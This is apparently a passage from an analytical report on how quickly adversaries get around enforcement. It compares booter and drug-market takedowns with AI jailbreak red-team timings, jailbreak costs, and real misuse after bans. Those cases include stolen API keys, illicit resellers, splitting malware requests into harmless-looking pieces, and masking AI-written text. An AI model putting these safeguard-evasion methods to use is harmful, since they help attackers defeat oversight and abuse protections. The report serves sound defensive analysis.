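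Operators had learned from the first wave. The median time from registering a new address to reopening fell from eight hours to two. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States, where the FBI could most easily take them, fell from 88 to 69 percent. The samples are small, and the return rate in the second wave was 100 percent partly because most operators willing to quit had already done so.

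The returning sites drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals, even though most had kept nearly the same name. But attacks recovered anyway. Vu and colleagues tracked them using two sets of honeypots, alerts from a security company and the booters' own totals. Weekly attacks fell by roughly 20 to 50 percent after the first wave, depending on the source, and were back to normal within about six weeks. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four sources.

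Even six weeks may overstate the effect of the seizures. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. Vu and colleagues say recovery took about as long after the 2018 operation, although Collier and colleagues had put that recovery at ten weeks.

New booters seem to account for much of the recovery. Customers could switch to another supplier, as methamphetamine buyers did when the Mexican product replaced the American one, so the seized booters' losses are a poor measure of the total number of attacks.

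### Is trust harder to rebuild than a website?

An operator can buy a new web address in minutes but needs many completed sales to build a good reputation. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Vendor Trust and Drug Pricing on Abacus* reports that trusted dealers on Abacus, another drug market, could charge more. When one of the two dominant markets unexpectedly disappeared, dealers who moved lost their ratings, and prices fell by up to 9 percent. Ratings and prices took about three months to recover, much longer than the one or two days most returning booters took to reopen.

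Infiltration does further damage because it can make a good reputation dangerous to keep. After Hansa, well-known dealers had to consider whether the police knew who they were, and moving to a new server did not remove that doubt. It resembles the fear of informants, which imprisoned cocaine smugglers ranked far above their fear of radar.

However, several findings count against the idea that attacks on trust have longer-lasting effects. Twelve of the 24 closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied were *exit scams*, in which a market's own administrators disappear with their customers' money. This is a severe breach of trust, yet trade across all the markets usually recovered within days. Users evidently stopped trusting one market without giving up on the rest. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters around the time of the 2022 seizures to make customers suspicious of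 real ones. Visits to the fakes peaked in late December, then dropped quickly, and the sites were mostly inactive after about a week. According to Vu and colleagues, forum users became more worried about arrest, but the volume of attacks still recovered.

*How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested two kinds of attack on markets. The researchers recruited 392 people online and put them in markets of three sellers and four buyers for 20 rounds. Sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and buyers rated them afterward. In some markets, the researchers replaced 20 percent of the ratings with random ones. In others, they made 20 percent of deliveries vanish without telling the buyers why.

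The false ratings had no effect on *market efficiency*, the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. Buyers tended to return to sellers they had dealt with before, so they needed ratings less. The missing deliveries cut efficiency by 70 percent and the number of goods sold by 18 percent, and sales kept declining over the 20 rounds.

This result weakens the case for targeting trust less than it first appears to. Buyers blamed the seller when an order never arrived, so missing deliveries also destroyed trust. The false ratings were random, whereas police could concentrate on the best-rated sellers. Still, the experiment suggests that buyers care more about their own bad experiences than about corrupted scores. A bank can create such an experience by cancelling stolen card numbers just after a criminal buys them, and an AI company can do so by banning a resold account.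 The players could not open a new market or work out why goods were vanishing, so the experiment shows how to damage a market but not how long the damage would last.

### Online and physical recovery times

The table compares these lags with those for smuggling drugs by air and sea.

| Clock | Online services | Physical smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| First workaround | About 1 hour for the fastest booters to reopen in May 2023 | Almost none after the 2025 boat strikes, since other methods already existed |
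| Spread | 5 days for most regular users to reach another drug market | 6–12 months for a new air route from Peru; about 10 years for semi-submersibles |
| Outcome | 6–10 weeks after the largest takedowns | Under 11 months after the boat strikes began; at most 2½ years after Peru's shoot-down policy |
| Repair | None that lasted: police seized nine booters again after five months, and all returned | None that lasted: semi-submersibles were still common 20 years after the first detection at sea |

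How fast a workaround spreads depends most on how easily it can be copied. A booter operator who loses a web address may still have the software and can send every customer the new address in one message. Smugglers who switch to semi-submersibles, by contrast, must pay for each vessel and find skilled builders and a crew.

The gap in outcome times is harder to interpret. Researchers count attacks directly, while an air operation took months to affect cocaine prices on American streets. A takedown is also a single event, whereas Peru kept its shoot-down policy in force. The earlier, temporary air operations over South America might be a closer match. Their effect on US prices had a relaxation time of about two months, which is not very different from the recovery time of booters.

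Closing a cryptomarket also leaves the drug supply untouched. Dealers keep their stock and need only another place to sell it, so a closure is comparable to a police crackdown on a street market. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni describe a crackdown in Vancouver that changed neither the price of drugs nor how often people used them, but moved drug use to neighboring parts of the city.

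## AI safeguards under controlled testing

Someone who wants to misuse a well-guarded AI model must first find a jailbreak, whereas booter operators only had to move a working service to a new address. Red-teamers time the search for a jailbreak, which gives unusually precise measurements of how long the first workaround takes.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours that Davies reported comes from tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two tests of safeguards against biological misuse. The testers broke one system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. For another system, released six months later, an expert had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tried.

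That is about 40 times as long, but the comparison covers only two systems. AISI did not name them, so they may come from different developers. If they do, part of the gap reflects a difference between companies rather than six months of progress. Davies's other timings show that such differences can be large.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
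| One model, by kind of misuse | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological) |
| Recent models, by developer | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Davies calls the time it takes to break a model a rough measure, but it does show where developers have put their effort. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097), although some researchers had expected smarter models to become harder to fool without any special work. AISI attributes the gains in resistance mainly to money and staff time spent on defenses such as extra training and classifiers. A more capable model can be easier to attack if its monitoring system has not kept up.

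A developer can therefore slow attackers in one domain while leaving the others almost unprotected. Such gaps matter less than they would in smuggling, where a crew can carry the same cocaine by another route. A person who wants help with a biological weapon gains nothing from weak safeguards against fraud, but can switch to another company's model.

### From testers' hours to calendar time

In February 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, invited the public to break a version of Claude guarded by new classifiers. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and someone first passed all eight levels after five days. Four people eventually did, one with a universal jailbreak.

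How many days a safeguard lasts depends heavily on how many capable people attack it at once. The five-day and 3,700-hour figures refer to the same defense. One person working 40 hours a week would need almost two years to put in 3,700 hours, but no winner can have spent more than 120 hours in the first five days.

Later classifiers resisted jailbreaks better. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on the defenses Anthropic described in January 2026. The testers found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one.

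Even so, 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it sounds. If testers find such jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, the result is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a rate as high as one per 570 hours of work (1,700 / 3). At that rate, a hundred equally skilled people working at the same time would find one in about six hours on average.

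The rate also changes when attackers improve their tools. On 17 February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set of safeguards to date" (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak within six hours, according to CNAS.

Six hours is slightly less than the seven AISI had needed for a system released in 2024 or 2025. Davies says his team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so the times can stay similar even as both sides improve. The two tests may also have covered different kinds of misuse.

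The next large test was of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 as the public version of a model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)." CNAS reports that AISI's testers developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic evidently did not count this jailbreak as universal. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on 12 June, that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that somebody would probably find one eventually.

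### The price of a jailbreak

Hours are hard to compare across teams, so the research nonprofit FAR.AI measured cost instead. It ran the same automated attacks against four models, using several hundred thousand prompts in all. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber attacks.

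| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber attacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 |

The models that are most expensive to break cost at least 240 times as much to break as the cheapest. Attackers can fall back on the weakest model. If an attacker can do the job with Grok 4.5, they have no reason to spend $14,000 breaking Fable 5, and making Fable 5 even more expensive to break would change little. Stronger safeguards matter most for tasks that only the better-guarded models can do.

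These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, expert testers who learned from each attempt found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. The $14,000 is an estimate of what the necessary searching would cost, not the price of a known jailbreak.

### Testers are not criminals

Testers are faster than most criminals, partly because they are specialists. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours. Testers also have permission to attack the safeguards. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers averaged almost two a minute, and an ordinary customer who kept sending forbidden requests at that pace would risk losing the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that its staff can look for jailbreaks and shut them down. A criminal must either go slowly or keep buying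 new accounts, and the testers' hours don't include the time this would add.

The first successful jailbreak in a test can come long before the first harm. Testers earn their pay or prize when the model answers, but a person who wants to attack a power grid or make a weapon still has to carry out the instructions. AISI also warns that a model's compliance does not show whether its answer is correct or whether a novice could use it.

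Other differences work in the opposite direction. A test has a budget and an end date, whereas criminals can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and they may far outnumber the testers. They can also choose which model to attack, while testers are assigned one, and they may keep what they find secret. If testers rarely find a way around a safeguard, that is therefore poor evidence of how long it will hold against everyone who wants to defeat it.

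Testing also changes the defense it measures. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to build universal jailbreaks (Beaumont, 2025). Testers report these flaws so the companies can fix them. If the fixes come before release, criminals face a stronger defense than the one the testers broke.

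### Why a fixed test says little about lag

Developers also test their models against fixed sets of known attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests are easy to repeat and useful for finding old weaknesses that have come back. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds on Astra for this purpose and tried new automated attacks.

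A fixed test uses attacks that are older than the defense, so its score measures how well the defense works before adversaries adapt. A safeguard that stops 99 of 100 known attacks scores 99 percent whether it falls to a new attack in 10 minutes or lasts for a year. The developer may also have trained the safeguard on the same attacks or similar ones. Estimates of drug interdiction in the 1980s also failed to account for adaptation, since they assumed that smugglers would keep using the same boats and load sizes.

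In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defense and broke most of the defenses more than 90 percent of the time.

The best commercial systems still show a gap, but a smaller one. Franco (2026), in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, tested both kinds of attack on two Claude models, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three other AI models checked each apparent success. The safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that followed a fixed pattern. The best attack that adjusted to the model's answers succeeded on 11.5 percent of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 6.1 percent for Fable 5, or roughly 900 and 480 requests. Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated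 pressure," although this attack failed on about 94 percent of the requests put to Fable 5.

A small failure rate offers limited protection if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Banning the account after ten attempts would cut that to just under 10 percent, until the attacker opened another account. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that some attacks with high success rates do not work consistently when repeated.

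Results also depend on which part of the defense a test covers. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59 percent of the requests in OpenAI's own set, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it below $14,000. This is probably because OpenAI's figure measures the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI's attacks also had to get past the classifiers around the model.

Fixed tests are more informative about how long old jailbreaks keep working. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports how many jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If all 11 were among the 91, then 88 percent of the jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 failed on Fable 5. This suggests that anyone who stockpiles jailbreaks could lose most of them when a single new model is released.

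But 11 of the jailbreaks worked on Fable 5's first day. For anyone who already had one, the time to a first workaround was zero, as it was for smugglers who responded to the 2025 boat strikes with methods they already knew. Hall expected the total to rise, because the suspension of Fable 5 cut the testing short. However, the count does not distinguish trivial jailbreaks from serious ones, and 0DIN compiled it from its own collection.

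### Does a jailbroken model lose ability?

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Researchers call this loss of quality a *jailbreak tax*. If the loss is large, a safeguard would still be useful after attackers had found a way around it, much as Mexico's chemical controls left methamphetamine producers with a weaker drug for several years.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the jailbreak tax at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and compared the models' scores with and without a jailbreak on multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, from five standard tests.

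| Model and task | Average share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, a small model | 33.1% |
| Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum effort | 7.7% |
| The same, with AISI's automated attack from February 2026 | 2% |
| A variant of Opus 4.6 on a longer task with several steps (preliminary) | About 40% |

Jailbreaking reduced the performance of more capable models less. When jailbroken, Opus 4.6 still beat the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests and came within a few percentage points of the ordinary Opus 4.5 on four. On these questions, the lost performance set an attacker back by about one model version, which is a short delay because developers release new versions often.

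The jailbreaks that worked also largely preserved the models' abilities. The automated attack got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifier, depending on the model, with almost no loss of ability. AISI's universal jailbreaks likewise produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The tax may be larger for the tasks that criminals care about most. Losses averaged 21.8 percent on the test that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12 percent on the one that relied most on memory. The 40 percent loss on the longer task fits this pattern, but it comes from a single preliminary experiment that used only some of the jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, so a less careful attacker would lose more. They still advise developers not to rely on the tax when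 arguing that a model is safe to release.

### How long repairs take

Companies seldom publish when they learn of a jailbreak and when they fix it. Fable 5 is an exception because the US government became involved. Amazon researchers got around its safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

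The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The first workaround came between 9 and 12 June, so the repair took 18 to 21 days at most. The engineering may have taken less time, because that period includes negotiations with the government. Legitimate customers lost the model for almost three weeks, although the public could exploit the gap for only about three days.

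The 99 percent figure comes from a fixed test of the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker who adapts might do better. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often and passes the blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Anthropic and officials disagreed about whether the jailbreak needed such an urgent response. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. According to CNAS, officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner." In a separate dispute, a researcher claimed a jailbreak soon after the launch. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. Without an agreed definition of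 a serious jailbreak, people can disagree about whether the first workaround has happened yet.

Anthropic has drafted a definition with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
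- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The last two relate to how quickly a jailbreak could spread. Assessors can also raise the level if a repair will take a long time, but they cannot lower it below the initial score.

If existing tools can do everything the jailbreak makes possible, the first score is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, whatever the other three scores are. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon findings, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would apparently get this rating, the lowest on the scale. That may be right, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that rates this jailbreak so low. The rating also depends on timing. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software,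 would have rated as severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find it. The same output would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it has not promised when the repairs will be finished. It is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It has also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Such programs can speed up repairs only if the people who find jailbreaks would rather report them than use or sell them.

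Anthropic released Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. In June, the company had cited the absence of any universal jailbreak, which is a higher standard. The new safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They also let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, so less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic openly allowed much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do.

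## AI misuse observed in the world

Red-team tests show how long specialists need to break a safeguard. It is harder to measure how long real adversaries take, because a researcher has to know when a company acted against them, what they did next and when. Bans are common, but the adversary's next move is rarely public. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), though some of those bans were for breaking other rules, such as the ban on using Claude from unsupported countries.

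### After a refusal or a ban

The table lists seven such cases, and only the first three have usable dates. Most of the seven come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Defense | Adversary's next move | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refuses to plan a smear campaign, mid-October 2025 | Ran the campaign without ChatGPT | About two weeks |
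| OpenAI exposes the "Stop News" propaganda operation, October 2024 | Made videos with other AI tools, and returned to ChatGPT | About three months at most for the videos, a year at most for the return |
| OpenAI disrupts the "A2Z" propaganda operation, 2024 | Used Claude | By 2025, and possibly before the ban |
| OpenAI bans scam centers | Tried to restart with altered behavior | Not stated |
| ChatGPT refuses to write malware | Asked for harmless-looking components | Not stated |
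| OpenAI blocks access from China | Connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location | Not stated |
| Anthropic has not yet released a new model | Attacked about 30 AI companies, hoping to reach it | Never succeeded |

In the first case, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who is now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators found matching posts, some from 27 October.

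The user had never depended on ChatGPT for the plan. The original request set out six lines of attack, and the progress report covered five of them. The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that teams there had tried open-weight models. The refusal therefore barely hindered the campaign, which achieved little anyway. In late November, no video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views. The user said that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, which probably hurt it more than the refusal did.

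Stop News, which a Russian marketing company appears to have run, changed its methods after OpenAI and others exposed it. It used far fewer AI-generated images and more text and video. By January 2025 its TikTok channel had an AI-generated newsreader, which OpenAI believes the operators made with another company's tool. They also returned to ChatGPT, partly to write prompts for video generators. OpenAI banned them again. By then, their main Africa-focused account on X had only 172 followers.

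OpenAI connected the A2Z operation to Claude only because Anthropic had published details of a propaganda operation on its own service. The people behind A2Z may have used both companies' models all along. OpenAI found that adversaries increasingly use several models at once. One Russian propagandist, for example, wrote articles with ChatGPT and apparently made images with Google's Gemini. Someone who already has accounts with two companies can switch immediately to one when the other bans them.

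OpenAI reports that scam centers also very often respond to a ban by trying to restart while changing some of their behavior. One Cambodian operation told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many people online consider a sign of AI-written text. Country-wide blocks have not kept determined users out either. OpenAI (2026) described a group, probably based in China, that had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and write posts criticizing American data centers.

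None of these adversaries is known to have given up, but an AI company can't tell whether someone who stops logging in has given up or moved to a model that nobody monitors.

### How much adversaries lose

Adversaries recover quickly when they lose little from a refusal or ban. In 2025 OpenAI banned a Russian-speaking malware developer who had responded to refusals by asking for pieces of code that also have innocent uses, then probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave this developer abilities that public sources did not. The scammers it banned that year mostly wanted translations and persuasive messages, which many other tools can produce.

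Propagandists have a harder time getting an audience than getting text. A member of a Russian network used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them posted by different accounts. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. When OpenAI bans the person who generated the tweets, the network keeps its followers and needs only another source of text.

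By 2026, hackers had more to lose if they were cut off from AI. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, although it chose its most notable cases and warns that they are not typical.

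Hackers can also use AI to adapt faster to other defenses. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security software and rewrite it until it went undetected. Security companies used to gain some time whenever they identified a hacking tool, because its makers had to rebuild it by hand. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get past new detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

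An attacker who can't do the work without AI has a strong reason to avoid being banned, and to pay for another way in.

### Stolen and resold access

Software connects to an AI model with an *API key*, which works like a password and bills usage to the owner's account. Customers sometimes leave keys exposed in public code, websites or phone apps. Criminals collect these keys and sell them through brokers, often to illegal resellers, who switch to new keys as the old ones run out.

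An attacker who uses a stolen key avoids paying for the attack and looks like the key's owner. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist's software searched for exposed keys, tested them and rotated among them, so its requests blended in with the real owners' requests. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Another criminal's software automatically switched to a victim's keys as soon as it stole them.

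Stolen keys make account bans much weaker. A ban stops the use of one key and may cut off an innocent customer, while an attacker with a stock of keys can switch to another almost immediately. Seizing a booter's web address has the same weakness when the operator has already registered several more. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to scams in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Blocking registrations makes it harder to open a replacement account, but it doesn't stop attackers from using keys stolen from existing customers.

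Repair is also harder because the leak is on the customer's side. The AI company can cancel a stolen key, but the customer has to find out how it leaked. One group distributed malware disguised as popular AI programs, including Claude Code. If a victim reset a stolen login, the malware stole the new one too.

Buyers of stolen access can themselves be defrauded. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins for resale. Such frauds resemble the missing deliveries in Gallo and colleagues' market experiment, and if they are common, resold access is worth less than buyers would expect from its price.

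### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

The strongest evidence from outside the AI companies comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, three NCSC specialists reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that the rise had begun.

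They attributed it to "agentic offensive frameworks," software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Developers had built these frameworks for red-teaming. According to the agency, attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The most prominent was Artex, which both criminals and state-sponsored groups used, according to the FBI. If a framework works with several models, an attacker who loses access to one model only has to connect the framework to another.

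Attackers were using both of the main ways around a leading company's safeguards, but this does not show that the safeguards were the reason. Some may have tried a well-guarded model and left after a refusal or a ban, while others may have started with open models because they were cheap. Peter Reuter raised the same doubt about the growth of the cocaine trade in Central America.

The NCSC also did not find that these attackers had gained new abilities. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and basic security measures would have prevented nearly all the incidents. The frameworks worked faster and more thoroughly than people, at low cost, but they were noisy, which made them easy to detect. A weaker model is good enough for attacks like these, so safeguards on the best models could not have prevented much of the rise.

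### Open-weight models as a fallback

In SOAR, the land route limited what sea and air patrols could achieve. Open-weight models limit AI safeguards in the same way, except that the models keep improving.

Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, and that an open-weight model matches it in July. If adversaries break the closed model's safeguard in March, it has protected that ability for two months. A safeguard that could hold for three years would protect it for only six months, because from July adversaries no longer need to break it. If the company adds the safeguard in May, it gets two months at most. In general, a safeguard deployed on the day of release protects an ability for the shorter of two periods:

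protection = min(L, G)

Here L is how long the safeguard would hold, and G is how long it takes for an open-weight model to offer the same ability. Once L exceeds G, strengthening the safeguard doesn't protect that ability any longer. The safeguard is still useful because the company will probably have released a better model by July, with new abilities to protect. A company whose safeguards always hold could keep adversaries G months behind indefinitely, even though it protects each ability for only G months.

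Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi was released in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. It performed competitively on structured cybersecurity tasks, so the gap on those tasks was about as long as the time between releases. But it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the gap was longer for the abilities that matter most to a skilled hacker.

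A single comparison can't establish the typical gap between open-weight and closed models, and each new closed model can widen it again. But later assessments still suggested that the gap was small. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said that by July 2026 open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed models. The UK AI Security Institute warned that open-weight models could soon have abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

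The gap also depends partly on how well companies police their own services. Developers can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. The technique is legitimate, but AI companies forbid competitors to use it on their models without permission. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling models without permission on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies dated the campaigns to at least late 2024 and described millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, some sent through proxies.

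Such requests are hard to catch because each one can look harmless. Anthropic explains that the pattern becomes suspicious when variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July 2026. OpenAI announced the disruption on 30 September, so the operators had up to 13 weeks. If distillation does help open-weight developers catch up, stopping it would keep them further behind and make every other safeguard useful for longer.

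Developers cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI found in 2026 that an old bypass still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it will keep working on downloaded copies even if DeepSeek blocks it in the next release. Axios reports that underground markets sell jailbroken and custom models, so many criminals do not need to find a bypass themselves.

A fallback can also be too expensive to use, but AI quickly gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs ten times too much to be worthwhile today would break even in about 11 months. Some costs have fallen much faster. In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level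 science test fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

### What limiting access to Mythos achieved

A company can also withhold a capable model from most people. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

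A rough calculation suggests that the restriction could have delayed wider access to Mythos's level of exploitation by at least nine months. If leading models had continued on the earlier trend, they would have reached that level in about November 2026. Open-weight models trail by two months or more at this kind of task, so they would have matched it in January 2027 at the earliest, nine months after the restricted release. The estimate depends on a trend that may not hold and on the gap for one Chinese model.

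On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Claude Fable 5, sooner than that timeline. Public access to these abilities then depended on Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon's researchers got around within three days.

Criminals do not seem to have done the same. Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models in the cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the attackers used its less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about two months of that period. The attackers may also have found the weaker models sufficient, or Anthropic may have failed to notice some misuse.

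The Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days provides better evidence that access limits can work. This person had already stolen working keys from an AI vendor and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. A stolen key gives access only to the models its owner may use, so when few customers can use a model, there are few useful keys to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups now target vendors, evaluators and members of trusted-access programs to reach restricted models.

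A delay of nine months, or even two, can help defenders if they use it. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, attackers cannot use a later open-weight model to exploit that flaw against them. Software makers made a record number of fixes in the summer of 2026, which suggests that they used the time, although other AI models and government warnings may also have prompted the fixes.

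### Adversaries who leave no trace

AI companies can report only the misuse they catch. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid being watched. Anthropic's data therefore probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Records of seized smuggling vessels have the same defect, since they leave out the vessels that were never caught.

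This selection can bias the measured lags in either direction. OpenAI knows about the campaign against Takaichi only because the user came back to have a report polished. It knows when it saw the evidence but not when the operators decided to go ahead, so the true lag may be shorter than two weeks. But adversaries who took a year to recover, or never did, are much less likely to appear in a threat report, so an average of the published cases would make adaptation look faster than it is.

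The companies also have commercial interests. Threat reports make them look vigilant, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the makers of open-weight models, which gives them a reason to emphasize the danger of those models. The NCSC doesn't share that interest, so its statement about open models is more convincing, although it too depends on the incidents that organizations choose to report.

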